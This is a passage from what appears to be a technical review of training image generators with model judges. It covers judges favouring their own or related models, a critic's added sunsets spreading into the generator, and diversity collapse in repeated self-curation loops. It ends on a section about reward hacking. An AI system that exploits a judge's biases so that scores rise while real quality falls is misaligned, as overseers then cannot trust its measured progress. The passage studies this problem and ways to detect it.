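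They also report that learning to draw better improved the model's understanding, but the evidence is thin. On MMT-Bench, five selected subtasks rose by between 1.4 and 5.1 points, but the overall score rose only from 49.76 to 49.92. On six other understanding benchmarks, one score rose slightly and five fell slightly. A safer conclusion is that the training left the model's understanding roughly unchanged.

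That stability matters for the reward too, because the judge in GvU's formula is the model being trained, as in SOLACE. The average reward for the weaker X-Omni rose from 0.018 to 0.038 during training, but part of the increase could come from changes in the judge. Scores from the detector and GPT-4.1 confirm that the pictures improved, though the paper includes no human ratings.

Other methods deliberately train both image understanding and image generation. *SUDER* (2025) treats generating an image from text and describing an image in words as inverse tasks, and uses each to reward the other. In *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026), the model writes questions about unlabelled images and learns to answer them. Its answers and captions then provide the reward for the images it generates. Since the judge changes along with the generator, the method uses a KL penalty to keep both close to frozen copies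 of the original model. The penalty limits the judge's drift, but it can't correct errors the original judge already had.

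## How judges favour related models and pass on their habits

Suppose a judge from the same model family as generator A gives A an average score of 8 and generator B a 7. A may simply draw better pictures. The judge may instead score A's style, such as its soft lighting, higher than people would. Or the judge may overlook A's errors, such as six-fingered hands, because the two models share a blind spot. The scores would look the same in each case. SRUM's gain was hard to interpret for this reason, because a relative of the trained model did the scoring.

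People's ratings of the same pictures show how much of the gap is real. If people also rate A a point higher, the judge's gap needs no further explanation, but if they rate the two generators equally, the extra point comes from the judge. Which pictures receive the extra credit shows whether the cause is a preference for A's style or a shared blind spot. A preference for soft lighting raises the scores of flawless pictures too, while a blind spot raises only the scores of pictures with the error the judge misses.

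### Correcting for quality

Research on this problem began with judges of text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared the scores that language models gave their own writing with those they gave other models' writing, and studied how a preference for their own writing related to their ability to recognise it. A strong model may score its own writing higher because the writing is better, so the raw comparison can't establish bias on its own. Subtracting people's scores from the judge's doesn't isolate the bias either, since the judge may be more lenient than people towards every model.

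Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle both problems with a regression. For prompt $i$, quality criterion $d$, model $m$ and judge $j$, they fit

$$\tilde S_{idmj}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S_{idm}+\gamma_j\,[m=j]+\lambda_{F(j)}\,[m\neq j,\;F(m)=F(j)]+\eta_d+\epsilon_{idmj}.$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the judge's score for an answer and $S$ is the average score people gave it. The term $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow people's. A square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the bonus it gives other models from its family $F(j)$. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each criterion and random error.

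The next table shows why the correction matters. It uses $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the values from the paper's illustration, and sets the other terms to zero.

| Quality of judge's answers | Quality of others' answers | Score for its own | Score for others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The self-preference is 0.25 in every row, but the raw gap ranges from almost nothing to nearly twice that.

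Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine language models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer. The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the annotators' ratings warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

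These preferences were small. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, and the self-preference was around 0.02, though that is enough to reverse the order of two strong models. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28. Adjusting for quality with such noisy ratings removes only part of a real difference in quality, and the rest can look like self-preference, especially for strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the annotators' ratings with scores from judges in another model family.

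### Comparing judges with one another

Human ratings are expensive, so another approach uses the other judges as the baseline. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied it to four families of open-weight language models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared the answers from each pair of families. Each judge made every comparison twice, with the order of the answers switched, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge scored its own answers, so the experiment measured only preference for the judge's own family.

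In this table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting a tie, or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers, as half a win. Family preference is the difference between the first two columns, computed before rounding.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Family preference | Same judge's support for own family minus others |
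|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The last column mostly reflects the quality of the answers, although it is the more obvious measure of bias. Its correlation with the families' overall strength was 0.95. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about half of the available support, which looks impartial by this measure, but the other judges gave the same answers only 42%. The Yi judge therefore favoured its family as much as the Qwen judge did.

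The judges are an imperfect baseline. If all four overlook the same flaw, the calculation counts the flawed answers as good. A Yi judge could also be right about an answer that the other three undervalue. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts on 248 comparisons to a statistical model of the judges' choices. The coefficient for family preference rose only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The human check is not decisive, because the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled.

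The evidence is weakest for Llama, which had the smallest preference of the four families. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no preference in an earlier generation of Llama models. When Awuni and colleagues repeated the test with smaller judges at higher numerical precision, the margins of error for both Llama and Qwen extended to zero.

Switching the order of the answers also changed the winner in 55% of comparisons, and in 79% when Gemma was the judge. Counting these reversals as ties removes the bias towards one position but hides any family preference in those comparisons. Among comparisons with a consistent winner, the average family preference was 0.211 instead of 0.067. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because some judges were consistent far more often than others and so carry more weight in it.

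A judge's preference for models from its own family can also change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Familiar text scores higher

One likely reason for these preferences is that a language model can usually predict text from a related model more easily. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

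Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the coefficient for family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiarity is therefore associated with much of the preference, but it may not cause it. For example, clear writing could be both easier to predict and better. Awuni and colleagues suggest varying the predictability of answers while keeping their quality fixed, which would directly test whether familiarity causes the preference.

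Familiarity could also explain some blind spots. If two related models have learned the same false belief, both will give a high probability to a statement of it, and neither is likely to mark it as an error.

### Judges that see pictures

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to vision-language models. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all the captions twice, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

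The study scored captions, not generated images.

To separate preference from quality, Koyama and colleagues first put each judge's average scores on a common scale, which removes differences in leniency. For each caption writer, they then measured how many standard deviations each judge's score was above or below the average of all twelve judges. A model's self-preference is this result for its own captions, and it was positive for all twelve models, with and without reference captions. If positive and negative results were equally likely and independent, all twelve would be positive once in 4,096 tries.

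With reference captions, self-preference ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. One value out of twelve can be at most about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, so InternVL2.5-8B was almost alone in scoring its own captions so highly. This doesn't show how many points it added, because dividing by the spread can make a tiny difference look large when the other judges nearly agree, as it does with the advantages in GRPO. A single unusual judge can also distort the result. Excluding LLaVA-1.5, which scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions very low, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's self-preference from 0.49 to 0.93.

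The evidence for family preference is less consistent. Four of the models use a language model from the Qwen family, which gives twelve pairings of a judge with a different caption writer. Nine of these pairings showed a preference. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 7% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other even though they come from different companies, so a judge from another company is not necessarily independent. Koyama and colleagues could not determine why these two models favoured each other, because the companies have not disclosed enough about the models' training.

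One example looks like a blind spot rather than a preference for a certain style. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood in a photograph as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave this caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks, probably because it had misread the photograph the same way both times.

Judges of generated pictures could also have blind spots of this kind. The familiarity explanation is harder to apply to images, because a vision-language model can compute the probability of a caption but normally not that of a picture. A related judge and generator might still share preferences or errors because they use the same image encoder or learned from the same pictures. Awuni and colleagues' design would also work for images. Judges and generators would come from several families, every judge would score every generator's pictures, and people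 would rate a sample.

Training can also make models related. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the captions of two later LLaVA models. One had learned partly from LLaVA-1.5's training data, and the other from captions written by a later LLaVA model. A generator that learns from a judge may likewise come to resemble what that judge prefers.

### A critic with a habit of adding sunsets

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* measures this effect in generated images. In the training method it studies, the generator draws one picture per prompt, and the judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, lists the picture's errors and writes a more explicit prompt. The generator is then trained to make its denoising predictions from the original prompt match those it makes from the revised one. After training, a short prompt should produce what previously required a longer one.

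The critic's revisions contain much more than corrections. If a user asks for four brown monkeys and the picture shows three, the word "four" is already in the prompt, so the correction just repeats it. All 1,341 usable first-round corrections repeated words from the original prompt, so the critic had to expand on the request to add anything new. Its revisions had a median length of 22 to 25 words, compared with 10 for the original prompts, and 59% to 74% of them added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested.

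To test whether the generator learns such additions, the researchers added one line to the critic's instructions, telling it to describe every scene as lit by warm sunset light. Other versions always added cold, overcast light or the look of a vintage film photograph. On the same 800 pictures, the sunset and cold-light critics agreed with the ordinary critic on about 99% of pass-or-fail decisions, so any new sunsets in the trained generator's pictures should come from the wording of the advice, not from different pass-or-fail decisions.

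The researchers then used a habit probe to look for these styles in the pictures. InternVL3.5-38B, from a different family than the critic, answered yes-or-no questions about each test picture, such as whether the scene was lit by warm, golden sunset light. The habit rate is its average probability of answering "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B, from the critic's family, also answered the sunset and plain-background questions for 12,000 of the pictures. The two models' answers about sunset light had a correlation of 0.98.

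The table gives the habit rates in percent. "Full revision" trains the generator directly on the predictions it makes when given the revised prompt. "Contrast" subtracts the predictions the generator makes when given a version of the user's prompt that describes the error, such as "three brown monkeys". The last column shows the paper's own method, Hindsight Twins.

| Generator | Critic's habit | Before | Full revision | Contrast | Hindsight Twins |
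|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Sunset | 1.4 | 87.1 | 98.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Cold light | 13.4 | 87.3 | 99.1 | 14.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Sunset | 2.2 | 82.1 | 99.6 | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Cold light | 7.2 | 52.3 | 57.3 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Vintage film | 2.6 | 84.4 | 99.9 | 2.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein | Sunset | 2.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 2.1 |
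| FLUX.2-klein | Cold light | 11.3 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 9.8 |
| FLUX.2-klein | Vintage film | 3.8 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 2.7 |

With the first two methods, the critic's habit appeared in more than half of the pictures in every row and nearly all in some. A test of prompt-following may not reveal this. For FLUX.2-klein with the vintage-film critic, the contrast method raised the Soft-TIFA geometric mean on GenEval 2 from 23.5 to 28.5, even though 94% of the pictures looked like old film. Soft-TIFA checks only what the prompt requested, so it doesn't penalise an added style. With the same critic, Stable Diffusion's score fell from 19.6 to 11.4, so the habit sometimes also damages prompt-following.

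The ordinary critic's habits had weaker and less consistent effects than those of the extreme critic that adds a sunset to every revision. Training on the ordinary critic's full revisions reduced the share of plain backgrounds from 62% to 48% for Stable Diffusion and from 51% to 40% for FLUX.2-klein, but left Qwen-Image almost unchanged. Even a rare habit can grow, however, as in one Stable Diffusion run with a contrast method, where the ordinary critic mentioned warm light in 4.5% of its revisions and the trained generator drew sunsets in 25.9% of its pictures.

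A judge that returns only a score has a less direct influence, because it can only reinforce sunsets that the generator already draws. If 2.2% of Stable Diffusion's pictures have sunset light, a group of 24 contains at least one such picture about 41% of the time. A judge that favours sunsets could therefore reinforce them regularly, though training would probably spread the habit more slowly.

### Why the scenery outweighs the correction

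The monkey example needs four prompts, simplified here.

| Symbol | Prompt |
|---|---|
| $c$ | four brown monkeys |
| $h$ | three brown monkeys |
| $r$ | four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset |
| $\tilde r$ | three brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset |

Let $v(p)$ be the generator's denoising prediction for prompt $p$, always from the same noisy picture. Training on the full revision moves the prediction from $v(c)$ towards $v(r)$. The researchers split that change into three parts:

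$$v(r)-v(c)=\underbrace{[v(r)-v(\tilde r)]}_{\text{three to four, critic's words}}-\underbrace{[v(c)-v(h)]}_{\text{three to four, user's words}}+\underbrace{[v(\tilde r)-v(h)]}_{\text{log and sunset}} .$$

The first two parts describe the same correction with opposite signs, so they largely cancel, leaving mostly the log and the sunset. At high noise levels, where the layout of a picture forms, only 5.7% of the squared size of Stable Diffusion's change lay in the direction of the correction. The contrast method uses $v(r)-v(h)$, which equals the first part plus the third, so it keeps the correction but also keeps all the scenery.

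Hindsight Twins keeps only the first part. The critic writes its revision with a gap in place of the error, and the researchers fill the gap once with the correction and once with what the picture showed. The training target is

$$v^\star=v(c)+2\lambda\sigma\,[v(r)-v(\tilde r)],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Both prompts contain the log and the sunset, so these should cancel. A small leak remains because the text encoder represents each word in the context of others, and changing "three" to "four" also alters its representation of "sunset". The researchers close this leak by copying the representations of the shared words from one prompt to the other. In a test with FLUX.2-klein and the sunset critic, leaving out this step reduced the share of plain backgrounds to 15%, compared with 62% when they included it.

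The critic's scenery is still useful as context. When the researchers restricted the critic to emphasising words in the user's prompt, Stable Diffusion's Soft-TIFA score with Hindsight Twins fell from 30.9 to 24.8.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered Soft-TIFA's questions. It is related to the critic, so bias towards related models could have inflated the method's gains. The researchers also had InternVL3.5-38B answer the same questions and ran GenEval's object detector. These are the results of training with the ordinary critic.

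| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

For two of the three generators, the gain was larger when judged by InternVL3.5-38B than by the model related to the critic. The two judges use their scales differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that family preference created the improvement. On FLUX.2-klein, the contrast method had a Soft-TIFA score of 27.3 at this stage of training, better than Hindsight Twins.

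Two further experiments with Stable Diffusion show that a critic's consistent preferences can do more harm than its mistakes. In the first, the researchers replaced half of the usable critiques in each round with critiques of other pictures. The Soft-TIFA score fell only from 30.9 to 28.4 and the habit rates did not change, because the mistakes did not all push the model the same way. In the second, they used the sunset critic and restored a quarter of the scenery term to the training target. The share of sunset pictures rose from 2.4% to 95.4%.

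Hindsight Twins also makes plain backgrounds more common, which nobody requested. With the ordinary critic, their share rose from 62% to 76% for Stable Diffusion, from 21% to 29% for Qwen-Image and from 51% to 57% for FLUX.2-klein. The paper describes this as preserving clean backgrounds, but the first two increases are large enough to count as a new habit. The researchers could detect the change only because one of the probe's four questions happened to be about backgrounds.

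## What happens when the loop is repeated

When a generator learns a trait that its judge prefers, the pictures scored in the next round already have that trait, so a slight preference can compound. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens to a generator that repeatedly retrains on pictures selected from its own output.

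One example is Midjourney, a commercial image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The user chooses one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures. A generator trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from those users' choices.

### How a preference compounds

Let $p_t$ be the generator's distribution of pictures after $t$ rounds. The generator draws $K$ candidates, and a selector with reward $r$ picks candidate $k$ with probability

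$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}} .$$

With two candidates, this is the same rule that predicts people's choices from preference scores. The next generator trains only on the selected pictures, and the theory assumes that it reproduces their distribution exactly.

Now take one picture $x$ competing with $K-1$ others. Selection multiplies its probability by

$$H(x)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right].$$

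When $K$ is large, the average of $e^{r}$ over the competitors is close to its expected value, so the denominator is close to $K\,\mathbb E[e^{r}]$. The $K$s cancel, which leaves

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb E_{p_t}[e^{r}]} .$$

The new denominator is the same for every picture, so after $t$ rounds $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$.

Suppose a generator draws two styles equally often, and the selector scores the first style one point higher than the second. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by $e\approx2.72$, so the first style's share after $t$ rounds is $e^t/(1+e^t)$. The table gives this share in percent, along with two variations. In the last column, half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection of real pictures in which the two styles are equally common.

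| Rounds | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 73 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 95 | 82 | 67 |
| 5 | 99 | 93 | 67 |

Using fewer candidates slows the takeover but doesn't prevent it.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that the formula for $p_t$ also describes a single round of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta=1/t$. Five rounds of selection are therefore like one round with a fifth of the penalty. If a method measures the KL penalty from the previous round's generator and uses the same judge every time, each step may be small, but the steps add up and nothing limits the total drift.

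### What happens to diversity

Two pictures with the same reward keep their original ratio, so the loop removes diversity only between reward levels. In the limit, the generator draws only the highest-reward pictures that the original generator could produce, in their original proportions. A judge with continuous scores rarely gives exact ties, but small differences in reward take many rounds to have much effect. If the two styles' rewards differed by 0.01 instead of 1, the favoured style would need about 300 rounds to reach 95% of the output.

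Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the expected value of $e^r$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, and the variance shrinks to zero as the loop continues. Progress therefore uses up the variety that it depends on.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, including planes, cats and ships. In each round, a flow-matching generator produced 50,000 pictures, and 2,500 were selected using a reward from a classifier with 92% accuracy. When the reward was the probability that the picture showed a plane, planes dominated within ten rounds. Another reward, the classifier's confidence in the class it found most likely, was not designed to favour any class. The shares of the ten classes still grew steadily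 more unequal, because the classifier's typical confidence differs between classes.

Real data limits the loss. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with two real pictures for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. They also prove a limit on the total KL divergence from the starting generator, but only if there are more than $K-1$ real pictures for each selected one, where $K$ is the number of candidates. With four candidates, that means more than three.

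Old pictures from the original generator would have the same stabilising effect as real ones. Both keep pulling the generator back towards the distribution it started with, including its faults.

### A theorem about the reward

The phrase "human preferences" in the paper's title is accurate when people make the selections, though the preferences are only those of the people selecting. When a model selects, the same theorem guarantees progress on the model's score, but the proof doesn't address real quality.

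Suppose people rate the second style half a point above the first, but the judge's error adds 1.5 points to the first. The judge then scores the first style one point higher, so the table above applies unchanged. Over five rounds of selection from many candidates, the reward rises and quality falls each time, and the worse style ends up with 99% of the pictures.

If the judge's score is quality plus an error, $r=Q+E$, each round multiplies a picture's probability by $e^{Q}e^{E}$, so repeated selection compounds the error as quickly as the quality. Over-optimisation within a single round can do similar damage, but over many rounds a fixed judge's bias can come to dominate the generator's output even if each round changes the generator only slightly.

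### Alternating between conflicting judges

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that two conflicting rewards can preserve diversity without any real data. Each selection uses reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and reward $r_2$ otherwise. With many candidates, a picture's probability changes by the factor

$$q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb E[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb E[e^{r_2}]} .$$

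Suppose one judge strongly favours watercolours, the other photographs, and the first makes 70% of the selections. With enough candidates, each judge almost always finds a picture in its favoured style. About 70% of the selected pictures are then watercolours, whatever their share was before, and the generator settles at that mixture.

The proof requires that the original generator can draw both judges' favourites and that no picture scores near the top with both. It also requires that each judge scores the other's favourites clearly lower than its own, and that selection makes every other kind of picture less common in every round.

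The size of the gap between the scores matters a great deal. If each judge scores its own style higher by $\Delta$, the mixture is stable when the factor is the same for both styles, which gives watercolours a share of

$$\frac{q\,(e^{\Delta}+1)-1}{e^{\Delta}-1}.$$

With $q=0.7$, the share of watercolours is 72% for a gap of 3 and 93% for a gap of 1. Below a gap of about 0.85, their share reaches 100%, even though the photograph judge still makes 30% of the selections.

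A compromise between two styles can displace both. Suppose two judges are used equally often, and each gives its preferred style a 1 and the other a 0. A photograph with a watercolour texture that scores 0.7 with both judges has a growth factor of 1.08, while both pure styles start at exactly 1, so the compromise spreads until it replaces them. When Falahati and colleagues moved the two judges' favourites close together in a simple simulation, the generator also collapsed towards a point between them.

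They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards that each favoured one class. The middle column shows their diversity measure, entropy, as the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

| Selection | Equivalent number of classes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two rewards, used 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two rewards, used equally | 3.0 | 77.6 |
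| Three rewards, used equally | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Five rewards, used equally | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Diversity collapsed with the 30–70 split. The two-style formula predicts this only for a small gap, so either the gap was small here or real retraining loses minority styles more easily than the idealised version. The falling FID isn't strong evidence that individual pictures improved, because greater diversity can also lower FID. Even with five rewards, only about half of the original diversity remained.

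Alternating between preference scores would help less than this experiment suggests. PickScore and HPSv2 are supposed to measure much the same thing, so they probably give their highest scores to similar images. If both overrate strong colour, each selection still favours it, whichever score is used.

### SAIL labels its own pairs

Unlike the fixed judges discussed so far, a judge that changes with the generator can compound its preferences faster. Suppose a generator draws hands with five fingers 40% of the time and six fingers 60% of the time, and the reward is the log-probability of the picture. If a frozen copy of the original generator computes the reward, six-fingered hands reach 84% after three rounds. If the current generator computes it, each round squares the ratio of six-fingered to five-fingered hands, and six-fingered hands reach 96%. Kim and Cho got better results from SOLACE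 with the current generator as scorer than with a frozen copy, but they didn't test this kind of repeated retraining.

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a changing judge that starts from people's choices. It first trains Stable Diffusion with DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. In each later round, the generator draws eight pictures for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts and scores them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring pictures for each prompt form a new pair, and DPO trains on a mixture of these pairs and the human-labelled ones. The paper gives the ratio of human to generated pairs as 0.25.

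The score comes from the mathematics of DPO, in which the reward for a picture depends on how much more probable training has made it. SAIL estimates this from denoising errors:

$$r(x)\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the picture, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the current generator's estimate of it, and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the estimate of a fixed reference copy. A picture scores highly if the current generator denoises it better than the reference does. The human pairs caused the first differences between the generator and the reference, so the score applies what the generator learned from those pairs to new pictures.

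The subtraction removes some of SOLACE's bias towards plain pictures, which are easy for both copies, but complexity still affects the score. If a picture's detail triples both errors, it also triples the difference between them, so detailed pictures can get more extreme scores in either direction. *CANDOR* avoids this by using the ratio of the errors.

These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

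| Stage | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.62 | −0.01 | 26.21 |
| After 50,000 human pairs | 20.80 | 0.07 | 26.38 |
| Self-labelled round 1 | 20.89 | 0.11 | 26.49 |
| Self-labelled round 2 | 20.95 | 0.17 | 26.65 |
| Self-labelled round 3 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 26.75 |
| DPO on about 800,000 human pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 26.57 |

The three self-labelled rounds raised PickScore by 0.20, which corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people would choose the new picture. SAIL's scores on ImageReward and HPSv2 overtook those of the model trained on all the human pairs, but its PickScore did not.

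The gains level off sooner on some metrics than on others. In the table, PickScore's gain per round shrank from 0.09 to 0.05. On PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 varied prompts, the last reported round lowered PickScore from 21.62 to 21.61 and ImageReward from 0.320 to 0.307, while HPSv2 still rose from 27.19 to 27.26. The larger Stable Diffusion XL had only two self-labelled rounds, and its PickScore fell from 22.53 to 22.51 in the second. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect many more rounds of improvement.

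The 50,000 human pairs matter in every round because they keep correcting both the judge and the generator. Without them, PickScore fell to 20.86 in the second round, below its level after the first. He and colleagues report that different random seeds began to produce similar pictures, the model's own reward scores became inflated, and the judge's accuracy declined. ImageReward and HPSv2 scores still rose in that round.

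The evaluation relies on preference scores, with no human raters. PickScore is not fully independent of SAIL, since it was trained on an earlier version of the same Pick-a-Pic collection. The results support the claim that a generator can extend a small set of preferences to new prompts, but they don't show how much of the later gain people would notice.

### A judge that learns from its own reasoning

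A repeated loop can also train the judge alone. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model learned to choose the better of two text answers about a picture. The study didn't test it on generated pictures, but the procedure shows how a judge might improve without new preference labels.

The model first makes pairs in which one answer should be better than the other. For captions and other long answers, it writes one description of the picture and another with deliberate errors. In one example, a downtown of modern skyscrapers became a quiet suburb of colonial buildings. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. It treats the most common answer as the better one if it appears at least five times, and uses a different answer as the worse one.

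The judge then compares each pair in both orders and explains its choices. Lin and colleagues keep the explanations only when the judge picks the intended answer both times, and train the next judge on those. This filter removes verdicts that depend on which answer came first. The share of data that passed rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

The table gives accuracy on two collections of answer pairs with known preferences.

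| Round | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.383 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.539 |

Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell in the third round and recovered in the fourth, while the other score had almost stopped rising by then. Lin and colleagues saw diminishing returns after the fourth round. Accuracy on safety questions rose only from 0.317 to 0.329, probably because the procedure never created harmful answers to compare. That is worse than guessing between two answers, which should be right about half the time. The final judge is much better than the original but still weak overall.

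This loop uses no human preference labels for training, but it uses other outside information. The pictures and questions come from an existing collection, and the researchers supplied the rule that an answer with added errors is worse. They also used the two benchmarks, whose labels come partly from people, to decide when to stop.

Mistakes that the model makes often remain a problem. If it miscounts the giraffes in most of its 16 attempts, the wrong number is labelled the better answer and the judge learns to justify it. Surprisingly, using majority answers gave better results than using the known correct answers, partly because more pairs passed the filter. Another reason may be that the judge can reach a right verdict through poor reasoning. In one case it picked the intended answer mainly for its style and missed a transcription error.

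### Deciding the winner in advance

Some methods avoid scoring by deciding in advance which image in each pair counts as better. SPIN-Diffusion (2024) always treats a real image from its training set as the better one, and an image that the previous round's generator made for the same prompt as the worse one. In theory, training stops changing the generator once its images have the same distribution as the training images, so it doesn't push the generator to exaggerate a style that a judge would score highly.

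This also limits how good the pictures can get. When the generator draws a better picture than the one in the training set, SPIN-Diffusion still labels it the loser. Such mistakes should become more common as the generator improves. The method also treats any fault typical of the training images as something to imitate.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make training pairs without needing the generator's pictures. They take an image that matches its prompt as the winner and transform it into a loser during training. In the simplest version, they replace it with a random image from the training set, so the loser for a prompt about giraffes might be an excellent picture of a robot.

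The same researchers tested different transformations in an earlier paper, *SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025). These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. They aren't directly comparable with SAIL's, because the same untrained generator has a different ImageReward score in the two papers.

| Training | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.58 | −0.15 | 26.17 |
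| Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners | 33.75 | 0.45 | 27.03 |
| DPO on human pairs | 33.19 | 0.04 | 26.46 |
| Blurred losers | 33.22 | 0.04 | 26.57 |
| Losers with two squares swapped | 32.71 | 0.24 | 26.64 |
| Random images as losers | 34.79 | 0.71 | 27.33 |

Using blurred and scrambled images as losers worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no losers. These images may teach the generator to avoid faults it rarely produces. A random image used as a loser is usually wrong only because it doesn't fit the prompt, so it trains the generator to follow the prompt.

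Much of the training signal in *SUDO* still comes from people's choices. The winners are images people preferred in Pick-a-Pic, and ordinary fine-tuning on those images accounts for most of the gain in ImageReward. Labels can also be wrong without a judge. For a prompt as vague as "a photo of a woman", one of the paper's examples, a random training image might fit as well as the winner. The random loser can also be as well made as the winner, so the comparison provides little information about realism or anatomy.

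The evaluation can also share the judge's preferences. For Stable Diffusion XL, the trained generator's picture scored higher than the original generator's on 94% of Pick-a-Pic prompts when measured by HPSv2, but on 61% when measured by PickScore and 51% by the aesthetic score. Peng and colleagues describe the new pictures as more vivid and treat this as an improvement. HPS gave higher scores to vivid colour in Hong and colleagues' experiments, so the 94% may partly reflect that preference, even though HPSv2 was not used in training.

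## Ways to limit reward hacking and to test whether a gain is real

Peng and colleagues' generator showed a large gain on one automatic score and almost none on another. When scores disagree like this, developers need to make the judge harder to exploit during training and also test the finished generator more strictly, because every remedy so far leaves some of the judge's errors in place.

### Penalising distance and stopping early

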